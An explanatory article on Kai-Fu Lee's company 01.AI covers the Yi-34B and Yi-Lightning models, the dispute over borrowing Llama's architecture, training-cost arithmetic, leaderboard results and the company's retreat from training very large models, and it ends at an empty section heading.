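# 01.AI and Kai-Fu Lee's bets on Chinese large language models

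## The founding of 01.AI and its first model, Yi-34B

The computer scientist and investor Kai-Fu Lee founded 01.AI in Beijing in 2023 to build large language models. These are programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which lets them answer questions, write and code. The company's first models, the Yi series, ranked high among those that anyone could download. Within two years, 01.AI had stopped training very large models and begun building products on models from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer. Lee defended his choices in public, and four of his positions amount to bets: that a new Chinese company could build a competitive model, that training could be cheap, that leaving the race for giant models was right, and that only three Chinese developers would survive.

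### Lee and *AI Superpowers*

Lee developed Sphinx, an early speech recognition system, at Carnegie Mellon University. He later founded Microsoft's research lab in Beijing, led Google's business in China and, in 2009, started the venture capital firm Sinovation Ventures (SiliconANGLE, *01.AI, led by AI pioneer Kai-Fu Lee, achieves $1B+ valuation*, 2023). In his book *AI Superpowers* (2018), he argued that AI had moved from an age of discovery to an age of implementation, and that this favoured China. In IEEE Spectrum's *Former Head of Google China Foresees an AI Crisis*, he reasoned that practitioners everywhere knew the main algorithms, so speed, execution, capital and data would decide the outcome, and China had an edge in each. He told a Fortune conference that the global race was about who could implement better, "not who can invent better" (Barrett, *Ex-Google Exec Kai-Fu Lee Says China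 Is Winning the Race*, 2018). A Chinese start-up that tries to execute a published design as well as the Americans is about as direct a test of that argument as one company can provide.

### Founding, money and chips

Lee announced the venture on 19 March 2023 as Project AI 2.0, his name for the wave of AI that ChatGPT had set off. He began assembling a team that month and started operations in June, according to Bloomberg's *AI pioneer Kai-Fu Lee builds US$1 bil startup in eight months*. By early July the company was testing a model of 10 billion parameters in-house and working towards 30 to 70 billion, according to TMTPost's *Chinese Tech Guru Kai-Fu Lee Unveils AI Large Model Company* (2023). Parameters are the numbers that a model adjusts in training, and having more of them generally makes it more capable and more expensive. In TMTPost's *AI Pioneer Kai-Fu Lee’s 01.AI Unveils Open Source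 Model* (2023), Lee is reported as saying that the team wrote its first line of code in June and had a product four months later. But the company was already testing the 10-billion-parameter model at the start of July, so some of the work probably began in the spring.

01.AI wanted Nvidia graphics processors, or GPUs, to train its language models. The US government had barred Nvidia from selling its most advanced AI chips to Chinese customers in 2022, and in October 2023 it extended the ban to slightly weaker versions that Nvidia had designed for China. 01.AI bought its chips before the second ban and borrowed from Sinovation to pay for them. "We basically bet the farm and overspent our original bank account," Lee told Bloomberg. Liao (2023), in *Kaifu Lee’s 01.AI Becomes Unicorn, Debuts ChatGPT-Like Model, Report Says*, put the debt at tens of millions of dollars. Lee estimated that the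 stock would last 18 months. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI Firm Stockpiled 18 Months of Nvidia GPUs Before Export Ban* pointed out that such a figure is hard to interpret, because larger models need more chips both to train and to run.

In November 2023 Alibaba's cloud division led a funding round that valued 01.AI at more than $1 billion. Lee did not disclose how much the company had raised, and the valuation gives little indication of how much it could spend. According to SiliconANGLE, two rivals, Zhipu and Baichuan, had each announced funding of $300 million in October. The Chinese press later grouped 01.AI, Zhipu and Baichuan with Moonshot, MiniMax and StepFun as the "six tigers" of Chinese language models.

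In a LinkedIn post quoted by The Decoder at the launch, Lee conceded that China was behind but said the new model "performs competitively at a global level". He told TechCrunch that OpenAI and Google did not offer their products in China and that somebody had to supply that market, in an interview partly reprinted in the blog post *Kai-Fu Lee Builds His AI Startup From $0 To $1 Billion Valuation* (2023). In his launch statement, he said that 01.AI had aimed from its first hire to become "the World's No.1" and that its team had the potential to compete with OpenAI and Google. The company planned to keep its next model proprietary and measure it against GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model.

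In 2023, Lee bet that a company starting from scratch, with a limited supply of chips, could match the best freely available models within months and compete with the leading American ones soon after.

### How 01.AI built Yi-34B

01.AI built its model in two stages, as most developers did. In pretraining, the first and most expensive stage, a model learns from trillions of words of general text. This produces a foundation model, which people can use to build many products. Fine-tuning, the second stage, is much cheaper and trains the model further for a task or a style of answer, such as conversation.

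01.AI wanted a model that would run on a consumer graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory but was still large enough for complex reasoning, according to its technical report, *Yi* (2024). It settled on 34 billion parameters, hence the name Yi-34B. At the usual 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter, a model of that size takes up 68 gigabytes. Quantization, which compresses the model by rounding each parameter to 4 bits, reduces that to 17 gigabytes and leaves some memory for the text being processed. Yi-34B's main rival, Meta's Llama 2 70B, would still need 35 gigabytes at 4 bits.

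Compression reduces accuracy somewhat. The researchers described the loss as close to zero, which slightly understates it. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects that developers then widely used to compare models, the compressed chat version scored 72.4 and the full version 73.5 when the prompt included sample questions with answers. Without the samples, they scored 65.8 and 67.6.

To make up for the model's modest size, 01.AI trained it on more text, 3.1 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) in English and Chinese. The researchers said they would rather have 3 trillion carefully engineered tokens than 10 trillion without extensive filtering. Most of the work was filtering. They started with a public archive of web pages and removed documents with blocked words, odd lengths or too many repeated lines. They then scored the rest with trained classifiers, including one that scored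 pages higher if they resembled Wikipedia and another that detected documents stitched together from unrelated sentences. They also grouped pages by meaning, discarded the poor groups, and deleted duplicate documents and passages. In Liao's report, Lee said 01.AI kept 3 terabytes out of 100.

The data advantage that Lee claimed for China in 2018 lay largely in what people do inside apps such as WeChat, but Yi-34B learned mainly from public text. Chinese web pages were a handicap because they had more pornography and gambling to filter out. Lee said the team used more English text than Chinese because the Chinese text was of lower quality.

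How much computing did this take? A common rule of thumb is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

Training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token: two to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and four to calculate how the parameter should change. The count includes every parameter in a dense model such as Yi-34B, but only those used for a given token in a mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the model for each token. Yi-34B, trained on 3.1 trillion tokens, therefore needed about 6 × 34 billion × 3.1 trillion, or 6.3 × 10²³, operations. Llama 2 70B needed about 8.4 × 10²³, assuming 2 trillion training tokens, the upper end of the range the Yi researchers gave as usual for earlier models. By this estimate, 01.AI used about three quarters as much computation as Meta to train a model half the size.

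Training work is usually measured in GPU-hours, with one GPU-hour being one chip working for one hour. If each chip sustained 150 trillion operations a second, a plausible rate for Nvidia's data-centre chips of the time, Yi-34B would have taken roughly 1.2 million GPU-hours to train, or seven weeks on 1,000 chips. This estimate is consistent with the company starting in June and releasing the model in early November.

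The researchers deliberately trained Yi-34B past the compute-optimal point, the balance between model size and training length that makes the best use of a fixed amount of computation. They put that point at about 1 trillion tokens for a model of 34 billion parameters, and trained on three times as many. If the same ratio of tokens to parameters holds at larger sizes, the same computation would have suited a model of about 60 billion parameters trained on 1.8 trillion tokens. That model would probably have scored somewhat higher, but it would have needed nearly twice as much computation for each token of inference (running the finished model to answer users), and even compressed it would not have fitted on the 24-gigabyte card. Developers pay for training once but for inference every day, so the trade makes sense for a model that many people will use.

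For fine-tuning, the researchers wrote and polished fewer than 10,000 sample conversations and had engineers check every one. Other developers used hundreds of thousands or millions. In preliminary experiments, 01.AI's team had found that a small hand-made set gave better results than several hundred thousand examples from open sources. Fine-tuning took only 300 steps in batches of 64, enough for about two passes through 10,000 conversations.

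### What "best open model" meant

01.AI released Yi-34B on Hugging Face, the main site where developers share models, on 2 November 2023. Within days it led the site's ranking of pretrained models with an average score of 70.72, ahead of Llama 2 70B and Falcon-180B, a model from Abu Dhabi with five times as many parameters. *Yi*, 01.AI's own paper, published the following March, gives a more detailed comparison. The table shows a selection of its results. Big-Bench Hard is a set of difficult reasoning tasks, C-Eval is an exam in Chinese, and the last two columns are averages over two coding tests and two mathematics tests.

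| Model | MMLU | Big-Bench Hard | C-Eval | Code | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 83.0 | 86.7 | 69.9 | 65.3 | 66.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 69.1 | 70.1 | 52.5 | 54.8 | 35.6 |
| Llama 2 70B | 69.7 | 64.9 | 50.1 | 38.4 | 35.2 |
| Qwen-14B | 66.7 | 53.4 | 72.1 | 40.6 | 43.1 |
| Yi-34B | 76.3 | 54.3 | 81.4 | 32.1 | 40.8 |

Yi-34B comfortably beat Llama 2 70B and GPT-3.5 on general knowledge, and it beat GPT-4 on the Chinese exam. On coding, it trailed GPT-3.5 by more than 20 points and also trailed Llama 2 and Qwen-14B, an Alibaba model less than half its size. The researchers said this was because they had deliberately kept large amounts of code and mathematics out of the pretraining text, believing that later training could add those skills.

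The Big-Bench Hard scores may be unreliable. At launch, 01.AI gave Llama 2 70B a score of 51.2, below Yi-34B's, but the paper lists it at 64.9, well above Yi-34B. The researchers warned that prompts and scoring methods differ between developers and can change results considerably.

People who used the chat version rated it about as highly as GPT-3.5. In Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which users compare two anonymous models' answers and vote for the better one, Yi-34B-Chat scored 1110 in December 2023, against 1117 for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 1243 for GPT-4-Turbo. Under the Elo formula used for the ranking, Yi-34B-Chat should win about 49% of its contests against GPT-3.5-Turbo and about 32% against GPT-4-Turbo. ChatGPT had appeared in November 2022, so on this evidence 01.AI was about a year behind OpenAI's public products when it started presenting itself as a competitor.

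Yi-34B was open only in a limited sense. It was an open-weight model, so anyone could download its parameters and run it. Researchers could use it freely, but companies seeking free commercial use had to ask for permission, VentureBeat reported. OSAI Index's *Yi*, part of a Dutch-funded catalogue of how open such models are, lists the training data as undocumented and the code for the initial training as sparse. Outsiders could therefore build on the model, but they could not recreate it from scratch or check whether test questions were in the training text.

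### The dispute over Meta's Llama

Soon after the release, a developer posting on Hugging Face as ehartford thanked the Yi team for an "excellent model" and asked for a small change. The developer wrote that Yi had exactly the architecture of Meta's Llama, except that two tensors (named blocks of parameters) had different names. Many programmers had written tools for Llama, and those tools would work with Yi if 01.AI restored the original names. Chinese media covered this as a story about a celebrated company disguising American technology.

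01.AI's open-source director, Richard Lin, apologised in the same thread. Lin wrote that the team had renamed several things during its training experiments, had forgotten to change them back, and would now do so. On 14 November the company told Chinese outlets that its design built on the proven structure of GPT and drew on the industry's best public results, according to TechNode (2023). It also denied to the South China Morning Post that it had intended to hide where the design came from, according to the newspaper's *Chinese tech unicorn 01.AI admits ‘oversight’ in changing name of AI model*. In the same article, the developer who had raised the matter, a researcher named Hartford, said that sharing designs was normal and that models with the same architecture could have completely different training data.

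Hartford's distinction between architecture and trained parameters settles most of the dispute. An architecture specifies how many layers a model has, how wide they are, and how the parts connect. Yi-34B's fits in a few lines (60 layers, each 7,168 numbers wide, and so on), and anyone could read Llama's. The trained parameters are 34 billion numbers produced by months of computation on a particular body of text. Copying an architecture saves some design work and lets existing tools work with the new model. If 01.AI had copied trained parameters, it would have saved nearly the whole cost of the project, but its claim to have built a model would have been empty.

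The evidence suggests that 01.AI copied Llama's architecture but not its trained parameters. *Yi* states that the company based its code on Llama's and pretrained the models from scratch. This is the company's own claim, but an outsider who examined the files in the Hugging Face thread found a new vocabulary twice the size of Llama's, and Llama's parameters for reading and producing tokens would not fit such a vocabulary unchanged. After The New York Times wrote in February 2024 that Lee's start-up had built on Meta's technology, EleutherAI, a group that develops open language models, defended 01.AI. It explained that Meta had not invented the features that set Llama 2 apart from the original 2017 design. Several came from Google, and one, a method for tracking the position of words, came from researchers at the Chinese company Zhuiyi. Meta had published almost nothing about its training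 data or the software it used to train Llama, so 01.AI had to produce both for itself.

A narrower dispute over licences lasted longer. Some users argued that Meta's licence covered both Llama's parameters and the code for running it, and that 01.AI would violate the licence by adopting Llama's format. A contributor who had helped add Llama to Hugging Face's software library replied that Meta's licence did not cover the library's code. JosephusCheung asked about the status of the renamed model in *Ownership of Yi model derivatives* and was told that Yi used Llama's architecture but was not a derivative of Llama.

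The renaming was careless at best, and crediting Meta at launch would have avoided the dispute. But borrowing Meta's architecture was consistent with Lee's argument. He had said in 2018 that the algorithms were common knowledge and that execution would matter, and 01.AI's own work on Yi-34B was in execution. The company filtered text, kept a large cluster of chips running, and checked examples by hand.

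### How to judge a bet

Lee's actions in 2023 call for a different test from his forecasts. Borrowing money to buy chips may have been sensible, because export limits were about to tighten, even if the company later found less use for the chips than it expected. A forecast is right or wrong depending on what happens, however good the reasons for it were.

Many of Lee's forecasts are hard to prove wrong because they carry no date. The aim of becoming the world's best has no deadline, and neither does the prediction on 01.AI's website that the new AI would create an opportunity ten times larger than the mobile internet. In 2018, according to NYU Tandon School of Engineering's *Why China could win the ‘AI superpowers’ war against the US*, Lee predicted that China's sophistication in business AI could overtake America's in as few as two years, but "could" and "as few as" meant that no particular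 year would have proved him wrong. His plans for 01.AI were easier to check. He told TechCrunch in November 2023 that the company would release "dramatically better" models of 100 to 400 billion parameters over the next year to year and a half, or by about May 2025. He reasoned that larger models always outperform substantially smaller ones when the data and technology are equally good. Results from the Yi models supported this: Yi-34B and the smaller Yi-6B were trained on the same text, and Yi-34B scored 13 points higher on MMLU and more than twice as high in mathematics.

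One company is not enough evidence for a claim about China. Yi-34B ranked highly in 2023, but Lee was already famous, could borrow from his own venture firm and had Alibaba as an investor, advantages that few new companies in China or elsewhere have. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that by July 2026 Chinese labs such as Moonshot were cornering the market for cheap, customisable models. That would support Lee's view of China regardless of what happened to 01.AI.

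## Yi-Large, Yi-Lightning and the claim that training can be cheap

Lee introduced Yi-Large on 13 May 2024, six months after 01.AI released Yi-34B for anyone to download. *AI expert's large model beats OpenAI's GPT-4* (Cheng, 2024) reported that Yi-Large had more than 100 billion parameters, the bottom of the range Lee had promised the previous November. 01.AI kept those parameters private and sold developers access at $2.50 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens. According to *China is still waiting for its 'ChatGPT moment'* (Rai, 2024), Lee said this was far less than OpenAI charged for GPT-4 Turbo.

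01.AI entered Yi-Large in two rankings. According to CGTN's *AI expert Kai-Fu Lee's new large model surpasses GPT-4* (2024), it ranked third on 14 May, behind two OpenAI models, on AlpacaEval 2.0, a Stanford test in which GPT-4 grades other models' answers. A week later it ranked seventh of 44 models on Chatbot Arena and tied with GPT-4o for first place on questions in Chinese. In an online press briefing transcribed by the Chinese-language news site Wenxuecity (2024), Lee said 01.AI had started seven to ten years behind Google and OpenAI and was now about six months behind, because Yi-Large beat every model released before the previous November. Wenhao Huang, who ran model training, said at the briefing that the gap had never been that wide. Lee also admitted he could not be sure Yi-Large was the best model in China, since only three Chinese developers had taken part.

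Yi-Large went on sale during a price war. DeepSeek started it on 6 May by pricing DeepSeek-V2 at 1 yuan (about 14 US cents) per million tokens of input and 2 yuan for output, according to KrASIA's *LLM prices hit rock bottom in China*. Zhipu cut the price of one model from 5 yuan to 1. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, then charged 0.8 yuan for its Doubao model, a price it called 99% below the industry average (Lim, 2024, *The race to lead China's AI sector heats up*). On 21 May Alibaba cut Qwen-Long from 20 yuan to 0.5, and four hours later Baidu made two of its smaller models free. 01.AI kept Yi-Large at 20 yuan, 40 times the new price of Qwen-Long.

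Lee told reporters that he would not match the cuts. He likened them to the tactics of Ofo, a bicycle-sharing company known for burning through cash, and said "we are Tesla", meaning that a good product need not get cheaper because worse ones do. He said 01.AI would sell abroad if rivals insisted on selling at a loss. But Alibaba and Baidu could use cheap models to attract customers to their cloud services, while 01.AI had no comparable business to support it.

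On the same call, Lee predicted that the cost of inference would fall about tenfold a year. 01.AI's own prices fell faster. Its next model, Yi-Lightning, cost 0.99 yuan per million tokens in October 2024, a twentieth of Yi-Large's price and 0.01 yuan less than DeepSeek-V2's input price in May.

### What $3 million paid for

Lee launched Yi-Lightning on 16 October. He said that pretraining had taken 2,000 GPUs a month and a half and cost a little over $3 million, according to TMTPost's *Top LLMs in China and the U.S. Only 5 Months Apart* (2024). He later compared this with the $80 million to $100 million that OpenAI had reportedly spent on GPT-4 and a rumoured $1 billion for GPT-5. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese company trained GPT-4 rival with just 2,000 GPUs* shortened his remarks so that he seemed to deny that more computation produces better models. In the fuller version in TechRadar's *OpenAI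 spent $80M to $100M training GPT-4*, Lee agreed that it does and said only that a company with excellent engineering did not have to "spend a billion dollars to train a great model".

The figures are consistent with each other:

2,000 GPUs × 45 days × 24 hours = 2.16 million GPU-hours

$3 million ÷ 2.16 million GPU-hours ≈ $1.39 per GPU-hour

That is a plausible price for renting a chip. DeepSeek later assumed $2 an hour when estimating the cost of one of its own training runs, and at that rate Yi-Lightning would have cost $4.3 million. Elsewhere in the TMTPost interview, Lee put the cost at $3 million to $4 million per run.

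Tom's Hardware objected that the numbers "do not add up", because one Nvidia H100 cost around $30,000 and 2,000 of them would therefore cost $6 million. They would actually cost $60 million, which makes the objection look much stronger, but Tom's Hardware was still comparing the price of owning chips with the cost of using them for six weeks. If a chip lasts four years, 45 days use up about 3% of its life, or $1.8 million of the $60 million. That leaves $1.2 million of the claimed $3 million for electricity, networking and the building, so the claim holds up as an estimate of the cost of one run.

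That figure does not cover the full cost of having a model like Yi-Lightning. A company must first raise money for chips, which Lee borrowed to buy. It must also pay its engineers and run many experiments before the final run, all of which use chips. The *Yi-Lightning Technical Report* (2024) says 01.AI settled the mix of training text through "extensive experimentation", and it describes designs the company tried that slowed training down or constrained the model too much. Fine-tuning had also grown. The company had praised the hand-checked set of fewer than 10,000 conversations it used for Yi-34B, but for Yi-Lightning it used 1.6 million samples, many of them generated by machine.

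The comparison with GPT-4 also makes 01.AI look better than it should, because repeating a result usually costs less than getting it first. GPT-4 came out 19 months before Yi-Lightning, so the researchers who built Yi-Lightning could use better chips and read what others had published since. They also used "multiple advanced models", which they did not name, to write sample answers for fine-tuning.

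### How the design saves money

Yi-Lightning is a mixture of experts. In each layer, a router sends each token to a few of many small networks, called experts. 01.AI split each expert into smaller ones and had the router choose more of them, an idea it took from DeepSeek's researchers. If a layer has 16 experts and the router picks 2, there are 120 possible pairs. If each expert is split into four, the router can pick 8 of 64 for the same amount of computation, and there are more than 4 billion possible combinations. The model can then match its experts to a token much more closely. 01.AI didn't make the experts as small as possible because very fine splitting slowed training.

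The experts sit on different chips, which creates a scheduling problem. If the router sends most tokens to experts on one chip, the others wait for it. The standard remedy is to add a penalty to the quantity that training tries to minimise:

penalty = α × N × Σ (fᵢ × Pᵢ)

Here N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the share of tokens that go to expert i, Pᵢ is the average probability that the router assigns to it, and α sets the penalty's weight. With four experts and an even spread, the sum is 4 × (¼ × ¼), or ¼, and multiplying by N gives 1. If every token goes to one expert, the result is 4. Training therefore pushes the router towards an even spread.

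01.AI's researchers found this rule too strict when applied to every expert in the model, because a router that must keep all experts equally busy cannot always choose the best ones. They kept it but gave it almost no weight (α = 10⁻⁶). They gave more weight to balance within each group of experts that share linked chips (10⁻⁴), and the most to balance within smaller partitions of a group (10⁻³), where uneven traffic between chips caused the delays.

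A third saving comes when the model answers users. To avoid rereading the whole text for every new token, a language model keeps a KV cache, which stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for each earlier token in each layer. The cache grows with the length of the text, and in long conversations it limits how many users one chip can serve. 01.AI reported cutting the cache's size by up to 82.8%.

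Two changes account for the cut. In every four layers, only one attends to the whole text, and the other three look back over a fixed window of recent tokens. The layers that attend to everything also share their caches in pairs. Compared with an ordinary model, the cache that remains is

¼ × ½ + ¾ × (window ÷ length of text).

The first term is 12.5%. 01.AI did not publish the window size, but a window one-sixteenth as long as the text makes the second term 4.7%, for a total of 17.2% and a saving of exactly 82.8%. Yi-Lightning accepts up to 64K tokens, so the inferred window is 4,096 tokens. At the full 64K, nearly six times as many conversations fit in the same memory. Shorter texts save less. With the same window, the saving falls to 50% at 8,192 tokens and to 12.5% for anything shorter than the window, which would include many everyday chats.

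The researchers also described more ordinary engineering, such as storing numbers in 8 bits. They kept chips busy 95% of the time when many users were connected, compared with less than 70% in typical systems, and cut the time to save a backup during training from several minutes to three to five seconds. Lee put the resulting cost of inference at 10 cents per million tokens. 01.AI charged 0.99 yuan, about 14 cents, which fits his statement that the company added a small profit to its costs. Tom's Hardware called the 10 cents a thirtieth of the price of comparable models, but that compares one company's cost with other companies' prices.

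All these methods are credible, and other developers have used versions of most of them. But the Yi-Lightning report omits the model's parameter count, the number of training tokens, the number of chips used and the training cost, so outsiders have only Lee's word for the 2,000 chips and the $3 million.

### Sixth in the world

Lee cited Chatbot Arena as evidence of Yi-Lightning's quality. He had called it "currently the fairest method" in a June interview, translated in Geopolitechs' *Kai-Fu Lee's latest remarks on LLM and China's AI industry*. Yi-Lightning entered the ranking in sixth place, tied with Grok-2, from Elon Musk's xAI. It scored 1287, and the May version of GPT-4o scored 1285. Lee concluded that 01.AI was five months behind OpenAI, because it had overtaken a five-month-old OpenAI model. Under the ranking's formula, however, a two-point lead means winning 50.3% of contests, so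 the two models were practically level.

Yi-Lightning looked weaker on tests with fixed answers. The table gives some of 01.AI's own results. GPQA contains hard science questions, MATH contains competition math problems, and HumanEval contains short programming tasks. IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions. WildBench and Arena-Hard use open-ended requests, and GPT-4o graded the answers.

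| Test | Yi-Lightning | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Qwen2.5-72B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 50.9 | 51.9 | 57.8 | 49.1 | 53.0 |
| MATH | 76.4 | 76.0 | 74.0 | 82.7 | 67.7 |
| HumanEval | 83.5 | 90.5 | 88.3 | 86.0 | 84.1 |
| IFEval | 81.9 | 87.6 | 88.5 | 86.0 | 88.5 |
| WildBench | 65.1 | 59.3 | 54.7 | 59.9 | 51.6 |
| Arena-Hard | 91.8 | 92.9 | 85.6 | 90.5 | 71.2 |

Yi-Lightning came last of these five models in programming and in following instructions, but first or second where a judge compared the quality of whole answers. 01.AI's researchers acknowledged a "notable disparity" between the standard tests and users' votes. They suggested that they had put users' experience ahead of test scores, for example by not forcing the model to present mathematical answers in a set format. That example is odd because Yi-Lightning did better in mathematics than in the other fixed-answer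 subjects.

A more likely reason is that they trained the model on human preferences, which the Arena measures. For each request, Yi-Lightning wrote 16 answers, a second model trained on people's ratings picked the best and the worst, and further training moved Yi-Lightning towards the best one. The researchers called this kind of training key to the Arena result. Most developers do something similar, and making a product people like is worthwhile. But people also like long and neatly formatted answers. Two months before Yi-Lightning appeared, the Arena's organisers estimated the effect of length and formatting and removed it from the scores. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), this correction moved Grok-2 from second to fifth and its smaller version from sixth to eighteenth, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from sixth to fourth.

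*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) made a stronger criticism the following spring. It examined 2 million Arena contests and found that a few companies could test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best. Meta tested 27 before one release. Choosing the highest of several noisy scores inflates the result even if the versions are equally good. To demonstrate this, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. A model with more votes would have a smaller margin of error, but Yi-Lightning's two-point lead over GPT-4o is far too small to show which model is better.

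Huang had told reporters in May that nobody could tune a model for the Arena, because users' questions kept changing unpredictably. Singh and colleagues also tested this assumption, which 01.AI had relied on. They found that 7.3% of the questions from December 2024 were repeated word for word the next month. When they made Arena conversations 70% of a small model's fine-tuning data, its win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, while its MMLU score fell from 66.5 to 65.9. So tuning can improve a model's Arena ranking without making the model more knowledgeable.

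In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objected that the paper had undercounted open models and that its simulation of a 100-point gain from private testing did not use Arena data. The second objection does not affect the experiment with identical copies, which took place on the real Arena. LMArena also stressed that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases. The programmer Simon Willison replied that this missed the main point, since a company could still choose which of dozens of versions to release.

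None of this is evidence that 01.AI gamed the ranking. The researchers counted private versions only from January to March 2025, months after Yi-Lightning's debut. The "sixth in the world" ranking suggests that people who chatted with Yi-Lightning in October 2024 liked its answers about as much as those of the best American models from that spring. That was still a remarkable result for a company with 2,000 chips.

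### DeepSeek-V3 and the prices of 2026

Ten weeks later, 01.AI's competitor DeepSeek published better evidence that training could be cheap. Its technical report on DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek, 2024) gave the figures that 01.AI had left out of its own report.

| | Yi-Lightning | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 2,000 | 2,048 |
| GPU-hours | 2.16 million (calculated) | 2.788 million |
| Price per GPU-hour | $1.39 (calculated) | $2 (assumed) |
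| Cost of training | just over $3 million | $5.576 million |
| Parameters | undisclosed | 671 billion, 37 billion used per token |
| Pretraining tokens | undisclosed | 14.8 trillion |

Anyone can check the claim with these figures. By the rule of thumb, pretraining needed 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10²⁴, operations. DeepSeek used 2.664 million GPU-hours for pretraining, so each chip would have had to perform about 340 trillion operations a second, which is fast but possible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used different formulas and predicted 2.5 million GPU-hours. Meta had needed 30.84 million GPU-hours, on better chips, for Llama 3.1 405B, which performed no better than DeepSeek's model, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025).

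DeepSeek's result makes Lee's figure easier to believe. If 01.AI's chips ran at the same speed as DeepSeek's, its 2.16 million GPU-hours would have provided about four times the computation used to train Yi-34B. That is enough, for instance, to train a model that uses 30 billion parameters per token on 15 trillion tokens. In late 2024, $3 million could pay for training a strong model of that kind.

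DeepSeek warned that its $5.576 million figure excluded earlier research and experiments on designs and data. The company also used another of its models, R1, to improve V3's reasoning, and the figure doesn't include R1's training. DeepSeek's parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, already owned more than 10,000 Nvidia chips. Like Lee's $3 million, the sum that became famous as the price of DeepSeek's success covers only the last step of development.

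Lee's figures have supported at least three claims. One is that a company can train a competitive model once for a few million dollars. That was true in 2024, and DeepSeek did more than 01.AI to establish it.

Another claim is that such a model can be cheap to run, and this has largely proved right as well, though price is an imperfect guide to cost. In July 2026 a million tokens of output cost $50 from Anthropic's Fable, $15 from Moonshot's Kimi K3, $4.40 from Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and $0.87 from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, according to Gordon (2026), in *China's Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs*. Fable therefore cost 57 times as much as DeepSeek's model but only about three times as much as Kimi K3, the Chinese model closest to it in ability. Some of the difference comes from the frugal engineering that Lee described, and some from cheaper electricity. But Chinese companies also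 accept thin margins to win customers, and anyone can run an open-weight model without paying for the research behind it, whereas Anthropic's prices have to cover its research.

Lee's forecast of a tenfold fall in cost each year makes sense only for models of the same ability. The newest models have not become cheaper. Kimi K3 cost more per token of output in 2026 than Yi-Large had in 2024, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro cost about six times as much as Yi-Lightning.

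The third claim, that a company can stay at the frontier cheaply, has the least support, and Lee himself stopped short of making it. At the launch of Yi-Lightning he said that narrowing the gap with America any further would be very difficult, since others were training on 100,000 GPUs and 01.AI on 2,000. He promised that 01.AI would never give up pretraining but expected fewer companies to do it because of the cost. That expectation is hard to reconcile with a training run that cost $3 million. TMTPost put 01.AI's latest funding round at $250 million, enough for about 80 such runs. If the final run had been the main expense, none of the six tigers would have had to consider stopping pretraining.

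## The decision to stop training giant models

By October 2024, Chinese media were reporting that several of the six tigers had given up pretraining. At the launch of Yi-Lightning on 16 October, Lee denied it and said 01.AI "will never abandon pre-training", according to TMTPost. He added that a lack of money or chips would not stop any of the six companies that had enough good engineers and wanted to continue. Two months later, 01.AI broke up its pretraining team.

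In mid-December 2024, 01.AI laid off all its pretraining and infrastructure staff, including a team in Silicon Valley, according to a report by the Chinese outlet 36Kr that TechNode summarised. By the end of the month, Alibaba's model division, Tongyi, had offered jobs to the pretraining staff, and Alibaba Cloud had done the same for the infrastructure staff. On 2 January 2025, 01.AI and Alibaba Cloud announced a joint laboratory for industrial models. On 6 January a rumour spread that Alibaba was buying the team, and Lee denied it on WeChat that evening. He explained himself the next day in interviews with 36Kr and another Chinese publication, LatePost.

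### A sale or a transfer

Yicai's *Kai-Fu Lee Denies Report* (Wu and Lu, 2025) cited people close to the matter who said the two companies had agreed on a price for the team. The deal involved about 60 pretraining staff and left out the rest of 01.AI's business. Lee said that 01.AI was not selling its team, infrastructure or computing resources. In the 36Kr interview, translated in KrASIA's *Kai-Fu Lee sets the record straight on 01.AI's pivot*, he said that people committed to very large models had joined a laboratory led by Alibaba.

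Both accounts say the same people would go to work for Alibaba, and Lee confirmed to LatePost that they would become its employees. It is unclear whether Alibaba paid for them, and Lee did not quite deny that it had. When LatePost asked about other fees, he declined to give details and said only that the deal was not an acquisition of company assets, according to Wallstreetcn's translation, *In conversation with Kai-Fu Lee* (2025). He also declined to tell 36Kr whether the staff could have chosen to stay.

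Lee dismissed another rumour, that 01.AI had sold its chips to Alibaba, saying that the company owned none and trained its models on cloud services. This is hard to reconcile with his statement in 2023 that 01.AI had overspent its bank account to stockpile Nvidia processors. Lee did not explain the discrepancy, but the company may have disposed of the chips since then or paid in advance for capacity in another company's data centre.

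The team had also lost its leaders before the reorganisation. Wenhao Huang, who ran pretraining, left for ByteDance in August 2024, and Li Xiangang, another core member, left around the same time. Two months after Huang left, Lee promised never to abandon pretraining.

### What Lee gave up

Lee told LatePost that 01.AI would "still do pre-training" and was giving up only very large models. The company had planned a model called Yi-X-Large, bigger than Yi-Large, but dropped it in May or June 2024 after concluding that Yi-Large was neither fast nor cheap. From then on it would train nothing bigger than Yi-Lightning, and it would keep small training and infrastructure teams, which were already working on Yi-Lightning-V2.

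On a literal reading, Lee had not yet broken his October promise. But he told LatePost that 01.AI had seen the need for the new direction by the third quarter of 2024 and had then discussed it with Alibaba. That quarter ended two weeks before the Yi-Lightning launch. If his dates are right, he had already decided to leave the largest models to others when he made his unqualified public promise, and his listeners could not have known that he meant only the smaller ones.

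Lee also left open the possibility of stopping pretraining. He said that no company should continue it once its models were no better than those anyone could download, and that Yi-Lightning was still better on cost and performance. If that changed, he said, he would make "pragmatic choices". DeepSeek had released the open-weight V3 less than two weeks earlier.

### Lee's reasons

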